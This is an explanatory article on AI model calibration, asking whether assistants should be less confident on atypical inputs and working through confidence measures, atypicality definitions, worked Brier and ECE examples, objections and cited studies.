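# Should AI assistants be less confident on atypical inputs, and how can we test whether they are?

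## Confidence, calibration and what makes an input atypical

An AI model's confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is correct, whether in words, in numbers or through its output probabilities. An atypical input is one with few counterparts in the model's training data, such as a description of a rare disease, an obscure court case or a new kind of malware. Models usually make more mistakes on such inputs, but their confidence often falls much less than their accuracy.

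In a Brazilian hospital registry of 3,501 heart attack cases, 60.3% of patients had typical chest pain, while 4.8% had no pain in the chest or upper abdomen (de Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*). Among the patients whom emergency physicians assessed, 1.3% of those with typical pain died in hospital, compared with 9.0% of those without pain (the comparison does not adjust for age or other illnesses). Suppose a patient of each kind describes the symptoms to an AI assistant, and it names a diagnosis with 95% confidence both times. Should its confidence have differed? And how could we test whether an assistant's confidence differs between such cases by the right amount?

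### Reading confidence from an assistant

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) distinguishes three sources of confidence estimates: a confidence score written in the model's output, the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and repeated sampling.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) prints a prompt that follows each answer with a request for the probability that the guess is correct, given only as a number between 0 and 1. It helps to require a number. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that a method based on hedging phrases did relatively badly, apparently because such phrases can't be reliably converted into probabilities.

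Measuring confidence from token probabilities requires more access to the model. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. For a multiple-choice question, a tester can take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the answer goes and rescale them to sum to one, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) does. For an open question, the tester can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compute P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" a probability of 0.20, its confidence is 0.75. Some commercial interfaces do not return these probabilities, so outside testers often cannot use these methods.

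The remaining option is to ask the same question several times and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence score. Eight matching answers out of ten give 0.8. This works on any assistant but takes several times as much computation, and it fails when a model has learned a popular misconception, because the model will repeat it every time. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) warns that counting votes can make repetition look like certainty.

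None of these figures is the model's "real" confidence. A stated number is generated text, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that it may match accuracy on average without reflecting anything about the particular question. Which method works better can also depend on how common the question is. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists a 2024 study that concluded that probability-based measures work better than stated confidence on less common questions. A claim that an assistant is overconfident on unusual inputs is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure its confidence.

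### Measuring calibration

An assistant is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Checking this takes many questions, since any single answer is either right or wrong. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right, and it states 50% on the other five and gets three right.

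The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Both are 0.70 here, so the gap is zero, but only because two errors cancel: the assistant is overconfident by 0.1 on the first five answers and underconfident by 0.1 on the rest. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

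ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.1

In practice, calibration errors are often all in the same direction. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a question-answering test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed almost all its answers in the 90–100% confidence bin. In one condition, the 123 answers in that bin had a mean stated confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%, a gap of about 16 percentage points.

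The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01, a wrong answer at 90% scores 0.81, and any answer at 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that misreporting confidence cannot improve the expected score. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.21 for a report of 70% and 0.25 for a report of 90%. On four-option questions, guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 such questions to 15 models and asked for their confidence, and five of the models scored worse than that.

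When a bin holds few answers, ECE can show an error even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated. In the example, five answers had 90% confidence, but the closest five answers can come to being 90% right is 80% or 100%. Tests seldom contain many unusual inputs, so a high ECE on those inputs may be partly noise. Wider bins reduce the problem but let errors within a bin cancel out. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that nobody can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE without making assumptions about the data. They propose comparing answers with neighbouring confidence values instead of using bins.

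### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

A user may also want to know which answers to distrust, and error-ranking AUROC measures how well confidence identifies them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten-answer example has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs and lower confidence in 3, and the other 10 are ties, so AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62.

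Selective prediction uses the ranking to decide which questions to answer. The assistant answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise withholds the answer or defers to a person. With a threshold of 80%, the example assistant answers five of the ten questions (an answer rate of 50%). Its accuracy on those five, called selective accuracy, is 80%, compared with 70% on all ten.

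Suppose the assistant instead states 70% confidence on all ten questions and again gets seven right. Its gap and its ECE are both zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, and no confidence threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond ECE* (2026) uses a flat profile like this to show how little a perfect ECE guarantees. The Brier score is still 0.21 because it rewards both calibration and ranking, and here the gain in calibration exactly offsets the loss in ranking.

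An assistant can also be poorly calibrated even when its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If it states 99% on its seven right answers and 95% on its three wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, and discarding answers below 97% removes every error. But its average confidence is still about 28 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, and recorded its forecast for each. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the mean forecast was 0.617, but the model solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts still tended to be higher for the problems it solved,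 with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes, but a mathematician could have used the forecasts to choose which problems to work on, though not as literal probabilities.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single constant, gave competitive calibration but unsatisfactory AUROC. More generally, a correction that shifts confidence values without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, so better ranking requires new information. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) added information by combining two signals. On mathematics tasks, averaged over three open models, stated confidence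 from one run and agreement between two runs each had an AUROC of 0.71, while the average of the two signals over two runs reached 0.84.

A confidence estimate can get a good AUROC on an average test by responding only to how hard a question looks. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, checked for this by comparing saved versions of one model from different stages of training, on questions that one version got right and another got wrong. Both versions face the same question, so its apparent difficulty can't indicate which one got it right. For one open model, agreement between sampled answers did about as well over all questions as an estimator trained on those versions (0.886 against 0.890), but did worse on the questions where the versions differed (0.760 against 0.825).

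### Defining atypicality

In psychology a sparrow is a typical bird and a penguin is not. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, turned the idea into a quantity for classifiers, systems that assign each input x to one of several classes y. They define input atypicality as

a(x) = −max over y of log P(x | y)

where P(x | y) is the probability of meeting the input x among examples of class y. The formula finds the class in which x would be least surprising, and takes the negative logarithm of its probability there. Say that a certain set of symptoms has probability 0.05 among patients with an upset stomach, 0.001 among patients with a heart attack, and less in every other group. Then a(x) = −log 0.05, about 3.0.

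The definition differs here from the everyday sense of "atypical". These symptoms are atypical *of a heart attack* but typical of an upset stomach, so the formula counts the input as typical. It counts a painless heart attack as atypical only if the symptoms resemble those of no common condition.

Class atypicality is −log P(y), where P(y) is the share of training examples labeled y. A condition that accounts for one in ten examples scores 2.3, and one that accounts for one in ten thousand scores 9.2.

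Bayes' rule also combines P(x | y) and P(y), making P(y | x) proportional to their product. But a model's confidence need not reflect atypicality, because it depends only on how the classes compare. Suppose an input has probability one in a billion under class A and one in a trillion under class B. If the two classes are equally common and are the only options, the confidence in A is 99.9%, although the input is extremely unusual for both.

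### Estimating atypicality, and what each estimate misses

Nobody can write down P(x | y) for photographs or medical questions, so researchers approximate it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran training examples through a neural network and recorded its internal features, the values in the layer just before the output. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class, centred on the class average. All the Gaussians have the same shape, because estimating a separate shape for each class would take far more data. A new input is atypical if it has low probability density under every class's Gaussian. They also tried using the average distance to the five nearest training examples, with broadly the same results. Both estimates take little computation, but they need the internal features and a sample of the training data, which an outside user of a commercial assistant does not have. They also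 miss any peculiarity that the features don't capture.

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a prompt's atypicality can be measured directly as its negative log-likelihood, −log P(x). On a news-sorting task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues scored a report that Delta Air Lines might file for bankruptcy at 171.50, near the bottom of the range. A tennis story about a Houston businessman known as Mattress Mack scored 353.45, higher than about 94% of prompts. The tennis story also contains several garbled apostrophes, which probably account for part of its score.

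Prompt length also distorts negative log-likelihood, which adds up over tokens, so long prompts score higher whatever they contain. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, only partly corrects for this. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that perplexity was unstable on short sentences and lower on longer ones, even though all the text was of good quality.

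A worse problem is that unfamiliar inputs can get high likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) links this to simplicity, since plain images tend to get high likelihood whatever they show. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) notes a similar effect in text, where a token repeated twenty times can get a low perplexity because it is easy to continue, though it looks nothing like normal writing.

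Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested an explanation that coin tosses illustrate. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. But that sequence has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of occurring, and nearly every run has around 90 heads. Similarly, an input can be more probable than anything in the training data and still be unlike all of it.

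In direct comparisons, internal features usually detect unfamiliar inputs better than likelihood does. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used a summarising model trained on BBC articles to test ways of telling those articles from CNN and Daily Mail ones. They measured how well each method separated familiar from unfamiliar texts by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The perplexity of the summaries scored 0.424, worse than chance. A distance in internal features, corrected for the distance from general web text, scored 0.828 when computed on the articles and 0.958 on the summaries. But in a parallel test on translation, no method identified a collection of legal texts as unfamiliar, perhaps because it shared so many words with the training data.

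Likelihood still has some value as a measure of how typical an input is. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the two for OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They found that a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences appeared in that text.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so many studies of assistants estimate how common an input is from outside proxies, such as the popularity of a person or place, the prevalence of a disease, or the citation rank of a court case. These proxies are easy to obtain and explain, but they describe the world or its readers rather than the training data. They also ignore the form of the question, including its language. A question about a film star is a common input in English but may be a rare one in Amharic, even though the star's popularity is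 the same.

### Why rarity in training data lowers accuracy

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on facts that seldom appear in training text. It reports that accuracy falls nonlinearly as facts become rarer, with rare facts taking disproportionately more data to learn.

Models learn rare facts less well partly because training adjusts a model's parameters to make the text it has just processed more predictable, and the expected adjustment from any one fact is proportional to how often that fact appears. A fact found in one document per thousand gets ten thousand times as much expected adjustment as one found in one per ten million, and later adjustments from more common material can overwrite the rare fact. The training objective also favours safe generalities. In the survey's example, a model may continue a sentence about someone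 born in eighteenth-century France with "peasant", which is more likely to be right on average but is wrong about that particular person.

The link is a weaker tendency than this arithmetic suggests. Badhe and colleagues treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for a fact to belong to the "long tail", a term with no agreed definition. Haller and colleagues found that subjects with lower perplexity, which should be better covered, were not always more robust to changes in the wording of statements.

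### Four combinations of confidence and atypicality

Confidence and atypicality can vary separately, which gives four cases. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name each one and illustrate it with a picture.

| | Typical input | Atypical input |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Reliable: an ordinary photograph of a golden retriever | Extrapolation: a toy hog, unlike any in the training data |
| **Low confidence** | Ambiguous: a picture that fits both "hog" and "comic book" | Untrustworthy: an origami hog |

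The extrapolation case is the dangerous one because users can't tell from the confidence score that the answer may be wrong. The bottom row shows why it is hard to tell the cause of low confidence from the score alone. The model has plenty of relevant experience for the comic-book hog, but the picture fits two labels, so low confidence is correct and a clarifying question might settle which label applies. For the origami hog, the model's confidence is also low but may still be too high.

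Atypicality also differs from being out-of-distribution, which is a yes-or-no label for inputs from a different source than the training data. Atypicality is a matter of degree, and members of a small group within the training data can be highly atypical. For example, if forty of a million training photographs show a rare skin condition, those forty are in-distribution but atypical.

Atypicality is also different from difficulty. One question in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The book is famous and the question is plainly worded, but few people could answer it from memory. A sum set in an invented story about beekeepers on Mars is unusual but easy. Difficulty also depends on the model and changes during training.

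### Three hard cases

Simple facts in strange wording are a difficult case for the definition. Haller and colleagues took simple true and false statements and added typing errors or inverted the word order, as Yoda does in *Star Wars*. They then measured how well a model's internal features, or its probabilities for "true" and "false", separated the true statements from the false ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, separation on the original statements was nearly perfect, with an area under the curve of at least 0.96, but it fell as the wording became less probable. An easy question can therefore be atypical in a way that matters, and the definition should include it. Perplexity, the estimator, is less dependable than the definition, because translating the statements into French or Spanish reduced separation without measurably raising perplexity.

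An ordinary question can have a rare answer, as when a common headache turns out to be a brain tumour. Input atypicality is then low and the class atypicality of the correct answer is high, but nobody knows the correct answer when the question is asked. An assistant could compute the class atypicality of the answer it proposes, but that answer will be a common one. Lower confidence would not be appropriate anyway, because if 97 of every 100 patients with this description have a harmless headache, an assistant that gives that diagnosis with 97% confidence is calibrated, even though it is wrong about the other three. In language tasks, rare questions and rare answers tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that input and output probabilities were too closely correlated for a regression to separate their effects on GPT-3.5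 and GPT-4, so it used four versions of a word-swapping task in which either the input or the output was ungrammatical.

Some rare diseases, such as Huntington's, appear often in textbooks, novels and patient websites. Because atypicality is defined relative to the training data, these diseases are not atypical for a language model, and its accuracy on them should hold up better than their prevalence suggests. A test that groups diseases by prevalence alone will mix these well-documented rare diseases with obscure ones, so a modest confidence gap for the group may hide a large gap for the diseases that hardly anyone has described.

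## The argument for lower confidence on atypical inputs, and the objections

The proposal that AI assistants should be less confident on atypical inputs can mean three things:

1. Confidence should be lower on atypical inputs than on typical ones.
2. Confidence should fall further on atypical inputs than it does now.
3. Confidence should fall further than accuracy does.

The argument for lower confidence is that accuracy falls as inputs become more atypical, and confidence should equal the chance that the answer is right. If an assistant's confidence currently falls less than its accuracy, it should fall further. But the argument doesn't support lowering confidence by more than accuracy falls. If an assistant is calibrated on typical inputs, that would make it underconfident on atypical ones.

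### The premises

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the premise about accuracy for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one trained only to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once estimates the total probability of facts missing from the data, which the model can only guess. The bound applies to models whose output probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, as pretraining encourages, and not to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

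Experimental evidence also supports lower confidence on atypical inputs. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models give a possible word a higher probability than an impossible one, and in every comparison the models did worse when the possible word was atypical. The test's design partly explains this result, since models tend to give atypical words low probabilities anyway.

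Confidence should equal the chance of being right, mainly because people with different stakes can then apply the same number to their own decisions. This premise has to hold within groups of inputs, not only on average.

The premise that models' confidence currently falls too little on atypical inputs is empirical, and it may hold for some models and not others. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, found that image classifiers lost 7 to 40 points of accuracy on new subtypes of familiar categories, but only 2 to 16 points of confidence. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that recommend Amazon products.

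### A worked example

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, 900 typical and 100 atypical. It gets 90% of the typical ones and 50% of the atypical ones right, or 86% overall. If it states 86% confidence every time, its confidence gap and its ECE over the whole set are both zero. But its confidence is 4 points too low on the typical questions and 36 points too high on the atypical ones.

The Brier score detects this. When an answer has probability p of being right and the assistant states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Stating 86% for every question gives 0.120 over the whole set, while stating 90% on typical questions and 50% on atypical ones lowers it to 0.106.

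| | States 86% on everything | States 90% or 50% by group |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 900 typical questions | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| Brier score, 100 atypical questions | 0.380 | 0.250 |
| Brier score, all questions | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Nine-tenths of the improvement comes from the atypical questions, although they make up a tenth of the set. Stating confidence below 50% on them would undo some of the improvement. For example, stating 30% gives a Brier score of 0.29 on those questions, the same as stating 70%.

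### When to answer is a separate question

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and withholding an answer earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. So the assistant should answer when its confidence is above 80% and otherwise withhold. Kalai and colleagues note that, in general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes t the right threshold.

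An assistant that states 86% confidence throughout answers every question and scores 860 − 4 × 140 = 300 points. If its stated confidence matches its accuracy in each group, it answers only the typical questions and scores 810 − 4 × 90 = 450. Answering the atypical questions would lose 150 points, despite 50 right answers.

Accuracy falls by 40 points between the two groups, while the answer rate falls from 100% to zero. The assistant should still report a 50% probability of being correct in the less accurate group. The larger fall in the answer rate is probably why it can seem right for confidence to fall further than accuracy.

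Lowering an assistant's reported confidence instead of raising the threshold for answering can mislead users. Say an assistant has an 85% chance of being right about a rare disease, and its developer thinks an error there should lose 9 points instead of 4. The threshold should then rise from 80% to 90%, so the assistant should withhold its answer. The developer could get the same result by keeping the 80% threshold and making the assistant report 75%. But a user who would lose only 4 points for an error would then turn down an answer with an expected value of 0.25 points, and would have no way of knowing that the real figure was 85%.

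Uncertainty about the assistant's accuracy doesn't justify lower stated confidence either. If its accuracy on some kind of question is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, the chance that its next answer is right is 50%. Someone who dislikes the added risk can raise the confidence threshold for relying on an answer.

Some language models already use confidence and the threshold as separate inputs when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the open model Gemma 27B withheld more answers when its confidence was lower and when its instructions set a higher threshold. One extra point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold. Without such instructions, the model was as likely to answer as to withhold at a confidence of 38.6%, which would be the right threshold if a wrong answer lost only 0.63 points.

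Most tests encourage this readiness to answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer also scores zero, guessing never lowers a model's score. They propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold for answering, so that one model can behave well at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow such stated targets, because a training reward with a fixed penalty teaches a model only one level of risk tolerance.

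### A proof for a simple classifier

Yuksekgonul and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 3.1, that overconfidence grows with atypicality in a simple setting. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve centred on zero). Each input has one of two labels, and the probability of the positive label is

P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(β\* · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

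Here β\* is the list of true weights, β\* · x is the input's score (the weighted sum of its numbers), and σ turns a score into a probability. Logistic regression, with no penalty on large weights, estimates the weights from n labelled examples. Atypicality is ‖x‖²/2, half the squared distance from the centre, because a Gaussian's density falls with that distance.

Now sort the inputs by atypicality into K groups of equal size. The theorem states that mean confidence minus accuracy is at least zero in the most typical group and strictly larger in each more atypical group. It assumes that the true weights are small, that d/n is small, and that n is large enough. (An appendix prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof there supports the version in the main text.)

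Overconfidence grows with distance from the centre because the score and its error are both proportional to that distance. Suppose the estimated weights point in the right direction but are 20% too large. An input with a true score of 0.2 gets an estimated score of 0.24, so its estimated probability is 56% when the true probability is 55%. An input four times as far out in the same direction has a true score of 0.8 and an estimated score of 0.96. Its estimated probability is 72% when the true probability is 69%, so the gap has grown from about 1 percentage point to about 3.

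By the same arithmetic, accuracy also rises with distance, from 55% to 69%, because distant inputs are further from the boundary between the labels. In this setting, a perfectly calibrated classifier would therefore be more confident on atypical inputs. The theorem supports a larger correction to confidence on such inputs, but not the premise that accuracy falls on them.

The proof also doesn't give the size of the effect, which may be small. It relies on the number of dimensions, d, being large, and nearly all inputs are then about equally far from the centre. With 100 dimensions, almost all inputs lie between 8 and 12 units away, so the most atypical group isn't very different from the most typical one.

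Even the direction of the error depends on the setting. The theorem builds on work by Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), who proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that this kind of logistic regression is overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. They note that penalizing large weights generally reduces the error, and they show that replacing σ with a different curve can make the classifier underconfident at some levels.

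### How far the proof carries over to language models

A language model's final layer resembles logistic regression with many possible outputs, but its inputs are learned features that need not be Gaussian, and the true probabilities may not have the assumed form. Training may also remove some of the model's overconfidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by sampling repeatedly and grouping answers that had the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence.

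Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should already have made any easy improvement to a model's predictions. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence, making its favoured answers less probable would reduce its prediction error. A model that can estimate its own confidence before it starts writing can learn this correction. They prove parts of this argument and support the rest with experiments.

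But they measured calibration over whole datasets, which can hide a large gap on atypical questions, as the 1,000-question example shows. Training could correct that gap too if the model can recognise atypical inputs, but the incentive is weak because such inputs are a small part of the training data. The assistants that people use are also not base models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning broke the calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering. So Theorem 3.1 suggests how an assistant could become more overconfident on atypical inputs, but we have to measure whether one does.

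### Why uncertainty should grow away from the data

A Bayesian argument gives a more general reason for caution. Many settings of a model's weights fit the training data about equally well. Their predictions are mostly similar on inputs near the data, because the data constrains them there, but can differ widely on other inputs. A Bayesian prediction averages over all plausible settings, so it is less confident where their predictions differ. Standard training keeps only one setting and so doesn't take these differences into account.

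Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed this for a common type of neural network. With two classes and a Gaussian distribution over the weights, confidence is approximately

σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

where m is the average score and v is the variance of the score across plausible weights. Suppose m is 3 and v is 10. The single best setting gives 95% confidence, and averaging reduces it to 79%. Now move ten times as far out in the same direction, and suppose that the scores grow in proportion, so that m is 30 and v is 1,000. The single setting gives practically 100%, while the average gives 82%.

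So averaging caps confidence far from the data, but doesn't necessarily make it fall to 50%. In a later paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) add features that make the variance grow faster with distance, and confidence then falls to its minimum.

How much uncertainty grows on atypical inputs depends on the prior, which is the set of assumptions about the network's weights before it sees any data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, studied infinitely wide networks, where the Bayesian calculation can be exact, and found that common designs give uncertainties that don't reflect where the training data lies. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) also warns that a standard Gaussian prior on a deep network's weights guarantees little away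 from the training data. The argument explains why a good reasoner would usually be less certain on unfamiliar inputs, but applying a Bayesian method to an assistant isn't enough to make it behave this way.

### Objection: unusual questions are not always hard

An assistant would be wrong to lower its confidence on the sum about beekeepers on Mars, which is atypical but easy. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) separate atypicality from difficulty. They had a language model rate 16,108 test items on 18 scales, including one for atypicality and others for reasoning and knowledge. They included atypicality because a model may succeed on a common item by having memorised it.

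Familiar answers can also be wrong. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 45% when they chose obscure options and 3% when they chose popular ones, while their confidence stayed between 54% and 59%.

Both points count against lowering confidence by a fixed amount on every unusual question. They are compatible with calibration, which requires high confidence on easy unusual questions and low confidence on hard familiar ones. The premise that accuracy falls with atypicality describes an average tendency, so a tester has to check it for each domain.

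### Objection: confidence should respond to evidence, not rarity

A conclusive genetic test can justify 99% confidence that a patient has a disease that affects one person in 100,000. The prior probability already accounts for the disease's low prevalence, so lowering the confidence further because the disease is rare would count its rarity twice.

This is right about how rare the disease is in the world, but atypicality in the training data affects how well the model can interpret the evidence. A doctor who has read one article about the test has a reason for doubt that a specialist looking at the same result doesn't have.

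We can test whether an assistant's confidence already includes this doubt by comparing answers with the same stated confidence and checking whether accuracy still falls as inputs become more atypical. If it doesn't, confidence already accounts for atypicality, and lowering it further would do harm. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that accuracy did fall in the image classifier they tested this way, so the classifier's confidence did not fully account for atypicality.

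But rarity is a crude guide to confidence when better evidence is available. Suppose some feature of the 100 atypical questions splits them into 50 that the assistant gets right 90% of the time and 50 that it gets right 10% of the time. Stating 50% on all of them is still calibrated, but stating 90% on the first group and 10% on the second lowers their Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09. The assistant can now answer the easier 50, which adds 45 − 4 × 5 = 25 points and brings its total to 475.

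Evidence about the case can help separate right answers from wrong ones even among very rare diseases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Exomiser, a tool that ranks candidate genes from a patient's symptoms. Its top-ranked gene was correct in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases. In the 10% of those cases where the top gene's score was furthest ahead of the second's, it was correct 29.0% of the time.

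### Objection: blanket hedging makes warnings useless

If an assistant adds the same warning to every answer, users learn nothing about which answers to distrust. In the 1,000-question example, stating 50% on everything gives a Brier score of 0.25, about twice as bad as stating 86% on everything. With an 80% threshold, the assistant would withhold every answer and score zero instead of the 300 points it would get by answering everything.

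The proposal to lower confidence on atypical inputs avoids this problem if confidence stays high on typical ones. A warning on only the 100 atypical questions would be informative, since half of those answers are wrong, compared with a tenth of the rest. But it would cover only 50 of the 140 errors. The other 90 are on typical questions, because there are many more of them. Users who assumed that every answer without a warning was correct would be misled, so the warning can't replace a confidence estimate for each answer.

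### Objection: people with unusual needs would get fewer answers

All 100 questions that the assistant declines to answer in the example are atypical. The people who ask them may have a rare disease or an unusual legal problem, or speak a language with little training data, and they may have few other sources of help. Even when the assistant applies the same rule to every question, nearly all of its refusals can go to these people.

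In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied how withholding low-confidence predictions affects different groups in five image and text datasets. In each dataset, models could rely on a misleading association. For example, doctors use chest tubes to treat fluid around the lung, so a model could learn to detect the fluid by looking for a tube. It would then miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed or treated.

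As the models withheld more predictions, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group improved less or fell. On a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences, answering only half the questions instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. On a test of recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell because the model's most confident predictions for that group were more likely to be wrong.

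The cause was largely overconfidence. The worst-served groups had disproportionately many errors that were confident enough to pass the threshold, while some of their correct answers fell below it. Lower confidence on those errors would have helped. People with unusual questions also have the most to lose from overconfidence, since they often consult a model because they can't check its answer themselves, as Badhe and colleagues point out.

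These users would still get fewer answers from a less confident assistant if it withholds answers below a fixed confidence threshold. Instead, the assistant can give the answer with an honest probability that it is right and let the user decide whether to use it. A suggestion with a 50% chance of being right is useful to someone who can check it easily. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses only half a point, the threshold for answering is 33%. The suggestion is less useful to someone who can't check it or who will act on it regardless.

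Better confidence estimates for individual questions also help, since they let the assistant answer the atypical questions it can handle. Corrections that account for atypicality can help too. In a study of skin-condition photographs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that such a correction improved accuracy and calibration in every skin-tone group, without using skin-tone labels.

The most direct remedy is to make the model more accurate for the people it serves worst. Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before withholding any answers, and found that withholding answers then improved accuracy in every group. The training required a group label for each example, and developers often don't have those labels.

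## How far confidence follows accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

To find out whether confidence falls less than accuracy on atypical inputs, researchers have to measure both on the same inputs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this in 2023 after sorting test inputs by estimated atypicality and dividing them into groups of equal size.

### Sorting inputs by atypicality

Accuracy fell and expected calibration error (ECE) rose as inputs became more atypical. For ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, ECE rose at every step, from 2.9% in the most typical fifth of the test images to 8.4% in the most atypical fifth. For RoBERTa, a text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 0.5% to 6.5%. The largest rise, from 0.7% to 37.1%, was in a classifier that sorts small images into 100 classes.

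ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, but among images with similar confidence, the atypical ones were more overconfident.

They also tested classifiers trained on many examples of some classes and few of others. On one such version of ImageNet, accuracy was 71.6% and ECE was 1.9% for the most common fifth of classes, compared with 11.3% and 32.4% for the rarest fifth. These figures probably overstate the problem a user would face. They were calculated by grouping photographs by their correct label, which nobody knows in advance, and even a calibrated classifier can look overconfident on rare classes when we group its answers that way. Similarly, the assistant that is 97% confident a headache is harmless looks badly overconfident if we count only the patients with tumours. The test sets also contained as many examples of each rare class as of each common one, unlike the training data.

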